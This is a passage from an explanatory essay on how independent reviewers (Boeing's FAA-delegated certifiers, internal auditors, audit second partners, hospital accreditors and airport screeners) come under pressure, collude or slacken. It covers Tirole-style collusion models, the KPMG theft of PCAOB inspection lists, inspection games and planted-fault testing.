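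The FAA's 35 percent is much less precise. Even if the agency had chosen its 32 interviewees at random, the true share could plausibly lie between 20 and 50 percent. The interviews do give some idea of what the pressure was like. In *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, Levin quotes the agency's letter to Boeing, in which one employee said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing".

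#### Changes since the crashes

A law passed in 2020 required the FAA to give unit members advisers within the agency, so that they could raise concerns without going through Boeing. Boeing separated the administration of the unit from the company's design engineers and business divisions, and appointed an ombudsperson. In 2021 it agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for safety violations that included undue pressure. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five.

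The FAA expert panel, ordered by Congress, held more than 250 interviews before it reported in February 2024. It found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first. Some unit members said their assignments had been changed without their asking after they raised concerns. Others had missed out on an expected pay rise, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. These are individual accounts. This kind of retaliation is difficult to prove or prevent, partly because a manager can usually give another reason for refusing a rise.

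The panel also found that some engineers had barely met their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Each year, Boeing audited how well its certifying engineers performed their FAA duties, and supervisors who controlled the engineers' pay and careers took part in the assessment. This is close to having reviewers graded by the people they review, because the supervisors work for the company whose aircraft the engineers are certifying.

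Pressure also came from the FAA. FAA staff told the panel that the agency's managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who has resisted pressure from Boeing gains little if FAA managers then concede the point.

In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The FAA's administrator gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, instead of the six months the panel had suggested, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The agency renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years in 2025.

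That September the FAA also proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a unit member had found that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards and had said so, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit then pressed the member to approve the aircraft so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

### Internal auditors

Many companies employ internal auditors to check their records, controls and operations. The head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of the board, but executives often have a say in the department's budget and its staff's careers. In 2015 the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, published *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, by Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg. It included a survey of nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North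 America. About 55 percent said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49 percent said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area.

These figures cover whole careers, so they do not mean that half of all audit departments are under such pressure at any one time. They do not measure how often the auditors complied. Some requests to modify a finding may have been reasonable, since managers sometimes know that an auditor has misunderstood something. An instruction to stay away from a risky area is harder to excuse, and it leaves less evidence because the auditor never makes the finding.

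Some companies have promising employees spend a few years in internal audit to learn how the business works before they move into management. The company gets able auditors who might not have wanted a whole career in auditing. But an auditor who hopes to join the sales division next year has a reason to be lenient with its managers, even if they have no influence over her current job.

William Messier and colleagues found in 2011 that external auditors regarded internal auditors who were rotating through the job on their way to other posts in the company as less objective, though no less competent, and charged higher fees to companies that used them. The study did not test whether these internal auditors were in fact less objective. In 2015 Margaret Christ and colleagues found that companies that rotated staff through internal audit had worse financial reporting, unless they had other safeguards,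 such as close oversight by the board's audit committee. A wish to please future bosses may not explain all of the difference, because rotation also brings in less experienced auditors.

### The second partner

Audit firms have their own internal reviewers. American rules require a second partner, or someone equally qualified, to examine the main judgements in every audit of a public company. The firm may not issue its report until this person approves. Someone who led the audit in the previous two years usually cannot be the reviewer, which prevents partners from reviewing their own recent decisions.

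The second partner usually belongs to the same firm, but in a large firm she bears only a tiny share of the loss if the client leaves. Her relationship with the lead partner may matter more to her. They may have worked together for years, and he may have a say in her promotion or later review one of her audits. If she refuses to approve the audit, she also delays a report that the client expects on a fixed date.

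At Andersen, both the lead partner and a second partner approved Waste Management's accounts, and the SEC later sanctioned both. It is hard to judge from such cases how useful a second partner's review is, because they come to light only when the review fails.

Inspection results have the same limitation. A second partner should already have approved all the audits behind the 46 percent deficiency rate in American inspections. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But nobody outside the firms routinely counts the problems that second partners catch before a report goes out. Second partners could be preventing many bad audits and still missing the ones that inspectors find. Comparing draft accounts from before and after the second partner's review would help settle this, if firms were willing to share them.

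### What separation costs

One remedy is to take reviewers out of the department they check. As examples, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded body that decides whether Air Force rockets are ready for launch. Aerospace is free of schedule and cost pressure, and the rockets it verified failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These rates do not adjust for differences between the rockets or in how much their owners spent on them. The Board also chose its examples for their good safety records, so they do not show how often independent reviewers fail elsewhere.

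Aerospace could stay independent partly because it had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. A reviewer with less expertise may only be able to check paperwork. In 1992, the safety office at Johnson offered to take over some of the outside software checks, but it proposed only to verify that contractors had followed their procedures, not to examine the software itself. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the shuttle's code.

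Reviewers can be independent of the developers and still have the expertise to find serious faults. The Intermetrics staff had an average of 6.7 years' experience with shuttle systems, about half as much as IBM's staff, but they found serious faults that IBM had missed. The National Research Council thought this was partly because Intermetrics looked at how programs from different contractors worked together, which no single contractor had much reason to do. The Intermetrics staff also talked to the developers throughout the project. This gave them knowledge they could not have got from the finished code, though the council's committee acknowledged that it also exposed them to some peer pressure.

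At Boeing, stronger protection for certifiers seems to have made this kind of contact harder. Some employees inside and outside the unit told the FAA panel that they had become hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. Certifiers at sites far from the main factories near Seattle also felt less supported by the unit's managers, though the distance may have shielded them from some of the pressure.

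Even independent, well-informed reviewers may lack the authority to enforce their findings. The Navy addressed this by giving its technical authorities control over safety requirements. A submarine programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval both from the organisation that sets it and from the one that verifies compliance. In 2002 a task force proposed a similar arrangement for the shuttle, with an independent safety group holding one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop a flight. Whoever held that key would be blamed for delays, and would need a budget and a career that the shuttle programme did not control.

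## Collusion between reviewer and reviewed

A reviewer has less to fear from a producer who doesn't control her budget or career, but she may still keep quiet about a fault in exchange for a favour, a job or another benefit. Tirole published the standard model of such bargains in 1986, and most later theory builds on it.

### Tirole's model

Tirole simplified his model in 1992, and Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, sets out the simpler version. A principal hires a producer for a job that costs the producer either a little or a lot. The principal wants the job done in either case and cannot see the cost, so without a reviewer it has to pay the high price every time. A reviewer sometimes finds proof that the cost was low. The three parties know different things:

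- The producer knows its own cost and whether the reviewer has found proof.
- The reviewer knows only what she has found. She can show the proof or hide it, but she cannot forge it.
- The principal sees the finished job and the reviewer's report.

The principal first announces what it will pay for each possible report. The reviewer and the producer can then make a secret deal before the reviewer reports and the principal pays. No court would enforce the deal, but the model assumes that both sides keep their word. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, mention honour, friendship and repeated dealings as reasons they might do so.

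Suppose a contractor repairs a bridge for a city. The repair costs him either 200 or 300, and the city pays 300 unless its inspector proves that the cost was 200. If it was 200, that proof would lose him 100, so he will spend up to 100 to keep it hidden. Some of that money is wasted, because cash has to be disguised and a gift is usually worth less to the recipient than its price. If 40 percent is wasted, the bribe is worth at most 60 to the inspector.

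Suppose the city pays the inspector 30 for showing proof. The contractor can spend 60 on a favour worth 36 to her, which leaves her 6 better off and saves him 40. Any reward below 60 leaves room for a deal like this. To prevent it, the city needs a reward *R* that satisfies

*R* ≥ *k* × *G*,

where *G* is what concealment is worth to the producer and *k* is the share of each favour that reaches the reviewer. Here *R* must be at least 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the inspector finds proof on 10 percent of jobs, the rewards cost the city an average of 6 a job. The proof saves it 10 a job, so it is 4 better off than it would be without an inspector.

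If favours passed without waste, the reward would have to be 100 and the city would gain nothing by employing her, because it saves exactly what the contractor loses. But when a reviewer looks for faults, the principal often has much more to lose than the producer. A report of a cracked weld might cost the contractor 100 in extra work and save the city 10,000. The reward needed is still 60, which the city should be willing to pay.

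Under this condition, the city could keep inspectors honest with a smaller reward in two ways. It could make favours harder to pass, for instance by banning gifts or by rotating inspectors before they get to know the contractors. If 80 percent of each favour's value were lost, a reward of 20 would be enough. The city could also lower the contractor's stake, perhaps by letting him repair a reported fault without a fine, though he would then have less reason to avoid faults.

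Raising the stake has the opposite effect. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor's report to decide how to treat a manager. A heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, and therefore the cost of keeping the auditor honest. The shareholders therefore do not want the strongest possible deterrence, even if auditing is free and the law sets no limit on punishments. In the bridge example, a fine that doubled the contractor's stake to 200 would double the inspector's reward to 120.

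### Reviewers who would refuse anyway

Tirole showed that, in his model, a principal can always do at least as well with a contract that prevents collusion as with one that allows it. But real organisations seem to tolerate a good deal of collusion, and later economists tried to explain why.

Allowing some collusion can be better than paying to prevent it, because many reviewers would not take a bribe anyway. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, assume that some auditors are honest and others are not, and that the principal cannot tell which. To prevent bribery, it has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who needed no reward. Suppose a city saves 100 when an inspector reports proof of low costs, but one inspector in ten takes favours to hide it. Without rewards, the city saves 90 on average each time an inspector finds proof. If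 it paid every inspector 60 for reporting the proof, it would keep only 40. Rewards are worth paying only when more than 60 percent of the inspectors are corrupt.

The answer changes if the inspectors are looking for cracked welds that could each cost the city 10,000. If one inspector in ten is corrupt, the city would lose an average of 1,000 for every cracked weld inspectors find, far more than a reward of 60. The case for tolerating some collusion is therefore weakest where a missed defect does the most harm. Tolerance also weakens deterrence, because producers know they may get a corrupt reviewer.

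*Supervisory efficiency and collusion in a multiple-agent hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) models a supervisor who watches two workers and sometimes gets a false impression of how hard they worked. If she always reports what she saw, the principal will sometimes punish people who did their jobs. Allowing certain bargains between her and the workers can correct some of these errors and give the workers more reason to work, but only when she is moderately accurate. However, a principal would find it hard to permit only the useful bargains.

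### Hard and soft evidence

Evidence is hard if a reviewer can hide it but not invent it, as in Tirole's model, and soft if she can do both. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives the results of an experiment as an example of hard evidence and a subjective assessment as an example of soft evidence.

Some measurements are easy to forge. Baliga cites the sociologist Melville Dalton, who in 1959 described chemists at a factory who sampled the liquid in a series of vats every day. Their records showed that every reading met the laboratory's ideal, although the liquid was about three times as strong as it should have been and flowed about twice as fast. Dalton called the method "graphite analysis", presumably because the chemists had made up the readings with a pencil. A reading is much harder to forge if the chemist has to keep the sample so that someone else can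 test it.

Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, concluded that collusion need not cost the principal anything when the reviewer monitors how hard the producer works and reports hard evidence. Suppose a welder earns a bonus only when an inspector documents that he followed the correct procedure. He wants her to report proof of careful work. He loses the bonus whether she reports proof of careless work or nothing at all, so he has no reason to pay her to hide evidence. The bridge contractor did have a reason, because he earned more when the inspector reported nothing.

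Kessler concluded that principals should monitor what producers do rather than audit what they privately know. A software company, for example, could release code only when a tester shows that it passed, instead of releasing it unless she reports a fault. The developer would then gain nothing from her silence, although he could still want her to fake a pass if the company couldn't verify the evidence.

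#### Asking both sides

Soft evidence also lets the inspector make up reports of low costs if the city pays her 60 for each one. According to Angelucci and Russo, Tirole concluded in 1986 that reports based entirely on soft evidence were useless. Baliga showed that such reports can be useful, because the producer knows what the reviewer has found and the principal can ask both.

In the bridge example, the city would ask the inspector and the contractor at the same time whether the inspector had found low costs, and pay them as follows.

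| Their answers | City pays contractor | City pays inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Both say she found low costs | 200 | 60 |
| Both say she found nothing | 300 | 0 |
| They disagree | 0 | 0 |

The inspector cannot profit from inventing a finding on her own, because the contractor would contradict her and the city would pay neither of them. If she finds low costs, the contractor cannot profit from bribing her to hide them, because making up for her lost reward would take his whole gain of 100. The city's average cost is 6 a job, the same as with hard evidence. Baliga also makes the principal, here the city, forfeit a large sum whenever the two answers differ, since it could otherwise save money by bribing the inspector or the contractor to disagree.

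The scheme is more fragile than the equal cost suggests. If the inspector expects the contractor to say she found nothing, she would earn nothing by contradicting him, so both could keep quiet about what she found without exchanging any favours. Angelucci and Russo also note that Baliga does not consider what a reviewer might do alone for her own benefit. An inspector who has found nothing earns nothing whether or not she agrees with the contractor, so she could demand money from him by threatening to contradict him, which would cost him his fee.

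Angelucci and Russo propose appointing the reviewer before the work begins and paying both her and the producer more if the project succeeds. She then loses money if the producer stops trying, so she has a reason to promise him fair treatment. In their model, a reviewer with soft evidence is useless if she arrives after the work is finished, because she can no longer affect how hard the producer works.

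Tying a reviewer's bonus to a project's success requires a measure of success that everyone can see, such as profit. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on this year's profit would have her own reason to keep quiet about faults that will surface later. The arrangement probably suits a foreman who supervises a crew better than an auditor who is supposed to tell outsiders whether the profit is real.

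### Agreements not to look

A producer can pay the reviewer not to look, instead of waiting until she has found something. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of bargain and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model.

These bargains are harder to prevent when inspecting takes effort. Suppose the inspector has a 10 percent chance of finding proof, neither she nor the contractor knows beforehand whether she will, and she values the time and trouble of an inspection at 2. With a reward of 60, she expects to gain 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4 by inspecting. The contractor expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he can offer a favour worth up to 6 to her, and she will accept. The city has to raise the reward to 80 before inspecting is worth as much to her as the favour.

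If the chance of finding proof were 50 percent, a reward of 64 would be enough, only slightly more than the original 60. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's result that a principal can ignore agreements not to look when supervision is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Otherwise, they recommend widening the gap between the reviewer's pay for evidence and her pay for an empty report.

An agreement not to look for problems is also harder to discover afterwards, because the reviewer's files contain no hidden finding like the one in Andersen's.

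### Extortion

Large rewards for findings can encourage the opposite abuse, in which a reviewer threatens a producer with a bad report unless he pays. Suppose the city pays its inspector 60 for every fault she reports, accepts her word and charges the contractor 100. She has found nothing wrong, but threatens to report a fault anyway unless he pays her. He has to take the threat seriously because she would gain 60 by carrying it out. If there were no reward, she would gain nothing by reporting the fault, and he might refuse to pay.

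Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, found that a principal may do best to tolerate some bribery, because suppressing it could encourage extortion, but should never allow extortion. A contractor who pays 70 to hide a real fault is still 70 worse off than one whose work is sound, so he has some reason to be careful. If the inspector also extorts 70 from contractors whose work is sound, being careful gains them nothing.

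This ranking concerns producers' incentives, so it could mislead a principal who mainly cares about faults. When an inspector takes a bribe to hide a crack, the bridge stays unsafe, but an inspector can also extort money from a contractor whose bridge is safe. A city might reasonably accept a little extortion to avoid hidden cracks, at least until careful contractors stopped bidding for its work.

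In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) concluded that bribery and framing innocent people deserve the highest possible penalties. To their own surprise, they also concluded that officials who extort money by threatening to frame someone should not be punished for the extortion. An official who cannot safely extort money from an innocent person may frame them instead, which could leave that person worse off.

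The danger is much smaller when other people can verify the evidence. A city could pay only for faults that another engineer can see, and a software company only for bugs that someone else can reproduce. The inspector could still withhold proof of good work from a welder who needs it for his bonus. Giving the welder his own copy of the test results would take away most of her power to threaten him.

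### An occasional outside auditor

Random external audits, like rewards, can protect against bribery. Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model has two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and never collude. Using external auditors every time would waste money, but the best contract may require them at random.

Suppose the city sends an outside auditor to one in ten of the jobs on which its inspector reported nothing. Each visit costs 20, and the auditor always finds whatever the inspector hid. The contractor now has a 90 percent chance of keeping his 100, so he will spend at most 90 on a favour for the inspector. A favour that costs him 90 is worth 54 to her. If exposure would cost her 300 in lost earnings, her expected loss is 30, so she gains at most 24 from the favour.

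A reward of 24 is therefore enough. The city spends an average of 2.4 per job on rewards and 1.8 on outside auditors, for a total of 4.2 instead of 6. If each outside audit cost more than 40, the city would spend less by relying on rewards alone. The random rechecks in Gujarat worked on a similar principle, but real recheckers might eventually collude too, unlike the model's outside auditors.

### KPMG and its inspectors

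The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an outside reviewer of this kind for American auditors. Every year it inspects some of each large firm's audits, and it keeps the list of chosen audits secret until shortly before each inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG repeatedly obtained the secret lists. KPMG reviews its clients' accounts, but here it was the producer, because the inspectors were checking its audits.

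According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013. To improve its results, the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. He took confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality at KPMG, told him to share such information and to remember who paid him.

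Sweet then pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. On 11 May 2015 he told her he would deliver her résumé by hand. The next day he asked her for a confidential document, and she sent it. In June she told him the PCAOB had cancelled an inspection. KPMG offered her a job in July, and she started in August.

The most useful leak came from another inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada. In March 2016, soon after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, he telephoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients, but under audit rules it had 45 days to put its files in order. Sweet, Holder and others used the time to review KPMG's files on seven banks and suggest changes, and they gave the partners in charge of those audits a false explanation.

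The inspectors who then examined the files seem to have done their jobs honestly. They did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years, and they cited two of the audits as especially good. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected its audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. The new banks may have differed from the original ones, and the inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal, but the contrast is hard to explain without the leak.

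In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for that year along with his résumé, according to *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In February he told her he had "the grocery list" and gave her the final selection of 47 audits. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". The scheme ended when a KPMG partner who had received a warning about her own audit became suspicious and reported it.

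KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Wada was sentenced to nine months in prison. An appeal court later narrowed the law on wire fraud in another case, and the government conceded that it had not shown the PCAOB's information to be "property", as King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada, and Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported that the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two other KPMG partners had also been overturned. The dispute was about what counts as property, and KPMG had already admitted that its staff obtained and used the lists.

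It is unclear to what extent the jobs were a reward for the information. The SEC did not find that KPMG had hired Sweet in exchange for his files. Wada never got a job there, and friendship and resentment may have influenced him as much as the hope of being hired. Holder's case looks most like an exchange, because she was sending information while her friend was promoting her application.

Jobs are well suited to such exchanges. The employer gets work in return for the salary, and hiring former inspectors is legal and common, so very little of the favour's value is lost. In Tirole's condition, *k* is then close to 1, and the reward for honesty has to be nearly as large as the producer's stake. Requiring inspectors to wait a year or two before joining a firm they had inspected would make the favour worth less to them.

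Inspection lists are valuable for similar reasons. Wada could pass them on easily, without hiding faults or persuading colleagues to be lenient. KPMG has since cut the time for completing its files from 45 days to two business days, which makes a late leak nearly useless. The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the lists Wada supplied in 2017, because the audits on the February list were still in progress.

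## How hard reviewers look, and how they can be tested

A reviewer who is neither threatened nor bribed may still not look very hard. Looking hard takes time, and when reviewers find nothing, few principals can tell whether they spent a week testing thoroughly or an afternoon testing carelessly.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model this problem as the inspection game. A producer chooses whether to be careful or careless, and a reviewer chooses whether to look. Neither sees the other's choice. Carelessness saves the producer *g*, but he loses *P* if the reviewer catches him. Looking costs the reviewer *c*, and finding a fault earns her *R*. The model assumes that looking always exposes carelessness, that *P* is larger than *g*, and that *R* is larger than *c*.

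*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the only equilibrium is for the producer to choose at random whether to be careful and the reviewer to choose at random whether to look, so some carelessness always remains. If the producer were always careful, the reviewer would stop looking, and the producer would then do better to be careless. The reviewer would then start looking again, and the producer would go back to being careful.

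If the reviewer looks with probability *y*, carelessness gains the producer *g* − *yP* on average, while being careful gains him nothing. He is willing to mix the two only when these are equal, which gives

*y* = *g*/*P*.

If the producer is careless with probability *x*, looking gains the reviewer *xR* − *c*, and not looking gains her nothing. She is willing to mix only when

*x* = *c*/*R*.

Suppose *g* = 2, *P* = 20, *c* = 1 and *R* = 10. The reviewer looks 10 percent of the time, and the producer is careless 10 percent of the time. If the principal doubles the penalty *P* to 40, the reviewer looks only 5 percent of the time and the producer is as careless as before. Doubling the reviewer's reward *R* instead would halve carelessness, but she would look no more often. Each side's incentives change only what the other side does, which Rauhut (2015) calls the "strategic incentive effect"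 in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*

A less skilled reviewer makes both numbers worse. If she finds only half of the faults when she looks, she has to look 20 percent of the time to keep the producer in check, and he is careless 20 percent of the time.

### Does a heavier penalty really do nothing?

The counterintuitive prediction about penalties has some support. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, noted that many field studies had failed to find less crime where punishments were heavier, and suggested that this could be because inspectors check less there. This is only one possible explanation, since places with heavy and light punishments also differ in many other ways.

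In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), however, Rauhut and Junker used two laboratory experiments to argue that heavier punishment does deter, because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory requires. A producer who hears about a larger fine may become more careful without working out that reviewers will now check less. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also drops the assumption of perfect calculation and models populations in which strategies spread when they do better than average.

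Even calculating reviewers may need time to notice that faults have become rarer. A heavier penalty could therefore work for a year or two before its effect fades, and a short experiment would miss the fading.

A principal can also avoid this result by making the reviewer commit to a fixed rate of checking. If she checks 11 percent of the time, whatever she expects to find, the producer loses more from carelessness than he gains, so he stops. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds something similar for a longer game with a limited number of inspections: if the inspector can commit to her strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. With commitment, a heavier penalty is useful because it lets the principal deter carelessness with fewer inspections.

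The hard part is keeping the reviewer to her commitment. Once the producer is always careful, the reviewer loses 1 every time she looks and never finds anything, so she would be better off pretending to look.

### When the producer can hit back

The basic game gives the producer no way to make the reviewer regret a finding. Suppose he can impose a cost *D* on her for each fault she reports, through a bad rating or a lost contract. A find is now worth only *R* − *D* to her, so the rate of carelessness becomes

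*x* = *c*/(*R* − *D*).

The table uses the same invented numbers as before and is only an illustration.

| Cost of reporting a fault (*D*) | How often the producer is careless | How often the reviewer looks | Work that is faulty and gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 17% | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 25% | 10% | 23% |
| 8 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| More than 9 | 100% | Never | 100% |

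Until *D* reaches 9, the reviewer looks exactly as often as she did when reporting carried no penalty. A manager who counted her hours would see nothing wrong, even though faults had become several times more common. Above 9, a find is worth less to her than the effort of looking, so she stops looking.

In this model, mild retaliation does not benefit the producer, whose average gain stays at zero until the reviewer stops looking altogether. Real producers may retaliate simply because they are angry. The principal can cancel the effect of retaliation by raising the reward by *D*, if it knows *D*.

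### Adding a second check

Organisations that don't trust one check often add another. Suppose two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If each misses 20 percent of faults, 4 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if each relies on the other and misses 45 percent, about 20 percent get past both, the same share that one attentive reviewer would miss alone.

Two reviewers may also tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half the faults each reviewer misses could not be found by anyone using the usual methods. Two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of faults would then together let through 11 percent, even if neither put in less effort.

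A reviewer has less reason to look hard when a colleague checks the work after her, if she is penalized only for faults that reach the customer. Suppose the penalty is 10 points per fault and the colleague catches 80 percent of faults. Each fault she misses then loses her an average of 2 points instead of 10. The incentive reverses if her manager penalizes her for the faults her colleague finds, because the second check then makes her misses more likely to be discovered.

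Experiments suggest that people check less carefully when someone or something else is also checking. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, asked people to watch an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner checked the system less often, and the pairs did no better than people working alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone and half worked with a robot that had apparently checked the boards first. Of the defects the robot had missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and those paired with the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about the same amount of each board, so those paired with the robot may have been looking without paying much attention. These were short tasks with little at stake, and professionals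 might behave differently.

Evidence from hospitals is less direct. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check many of the doses, but the second nurse hardly ever worked out the dose independently, because the first usually told the second what to expect. Among doses that required a double check, those that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error. Few doses missed a required double check, so the comparison is imprecise.

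A second reviewer also sees fewer faults, because the first has removed most of them. If 10 in every 100 pieces of work are faulty and the first reviewer rejects eight of those, the second sees two faulty pieces among the remaining 92. Rare faults are harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

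### Planted faults

A principal can give a reviewer more faults to find by planting some, then removing them before the work reaches the customer. The economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) how planting faults can keep a reviewer working even when producers otherwise behave perfectly. In his model, the principal secretly tells the worker to shirk from time to time and pays the monitor for reporting it correctly.

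The inspection game shows why planting faults helps. The reviewer is willing to look only if at least 10 percent of the work is faulty, and in the basic game those faults come from careless producers. If the principal plants faults in 11 percent of the work, the reviewer will look every time. The producer expects this, so he is careful.

The principal could plant fewer faults by paying more for each. If the reward is just over 100, planting faults in 1 percent of the work is enough, and the average cost is still about 1 per piece of work. In Rahman's model, the planted misbehaviour can be as rare as the principal likes. In practice, large payments for rare events encourage cheating, and the luggage experiment suggests that reviewers would miss more of the faults.

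Planted faults also make it risky to hide a finding. Suppose that reporting a real fault earns a tester 10 but causes her 12 worth of trouble with the developer. She would keep quiet about any fault she knew to be real. If half of the faults she finds are planted ones, which cause no trouble, and she cannot tell them apart, reporting a fault gains her an average of

10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4.

The scheme depends on secrecy. The worker in Rahman's model knows when the principal has told him to shirk, so he could warn the monitor, and the two could share the reward. A principal can avoid this by planting the fault without telling the worker, but must then know the work well enough to make the fault convincing.

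#### Estimating what a reviewer missed

Planted faults can also show how many real ones remain. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in a program, and a tester reports 12 of them along with 30 real faults. She has found 60 percent of the planted faults. If she also found 60 percent of the real ones, there were 30/0.6 = 50, and 20 are still in the program.

With so few planted faults, the estimate is rough. Her true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent, which would put the number of real faults between 37 and 83.

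The estimate also assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) tested this in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, using a program with a record of real faults. Faults that people had planted by hand were harder to detect than the real ones. Small automatic changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, were about as hard to detect as the real faults. If the tester in the example finds 75 percent of real faults, there were only 40 of them, but there were more than 50 if the planted faults were easier to find than the real ones.

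Reviewers can do badly on such tests without any pressure from producers, so an organisation that blames every miss on fear or bribery will often be wrong. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 referees for the medical journal BMJ. The referees reported about three on average, and training made little difference.

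#### Airport screeners

Airports test their screeners every day with planted faults. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether she caught one. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested whether frequent threats improve detection by giving 125 new American screeners simulated bags to search. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5 percent or fewer did. After a session with many threats and feedback on every bag, they also did better on rare threats than they had at the start. All the screeners did the sessions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

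Inserted pictures test only how well a screener reads the X-ray. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scans and hand searches. A company that plants faults only in its code would similarly learn little about whether its testers notice a missing safety feature.

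### Rechecking hospital inspections

In a recheck, the second inspector looks for real faults, so nobody has to plant convincing ones. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, but the United States rechecked hospital inspections for decades. A hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can be inspected by a state agency or by a private accreditor that it chooses and pays. According to the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, 82 percent of participating hospitals relied on an accreditor in 2021.

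CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS then worked out a "rate of disparity", which *§ 488.1* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines with an example. State agencies recheck 200 facilities and find serious problems at 60 of them. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of the 60. The rate of disparity is

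(60 − 22)/200 = 19 percent.

The accreditor in this example missed serious problems at 38 of the 60 deficient facilities, or 63 percent. Dividing by all 200 facilities makes its record look much better, because the state found no serious problems at the other 140.

CMS published hospital results for 2016 to 2018, and its later report adds 2019 and the first five months of fiscal year 2020. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

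| Fiscal year | Hospitals rechecked | State found serious problems | Accreditor missed them | Rate of disparity | Share of deficient hospitals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 98 | 50 | 45 | 46% | 90% |
| 2017 | 95 | 47 | 43 | 45% | 91% |
| 2018 | 107 | 57 | 50 | 47% | 88% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
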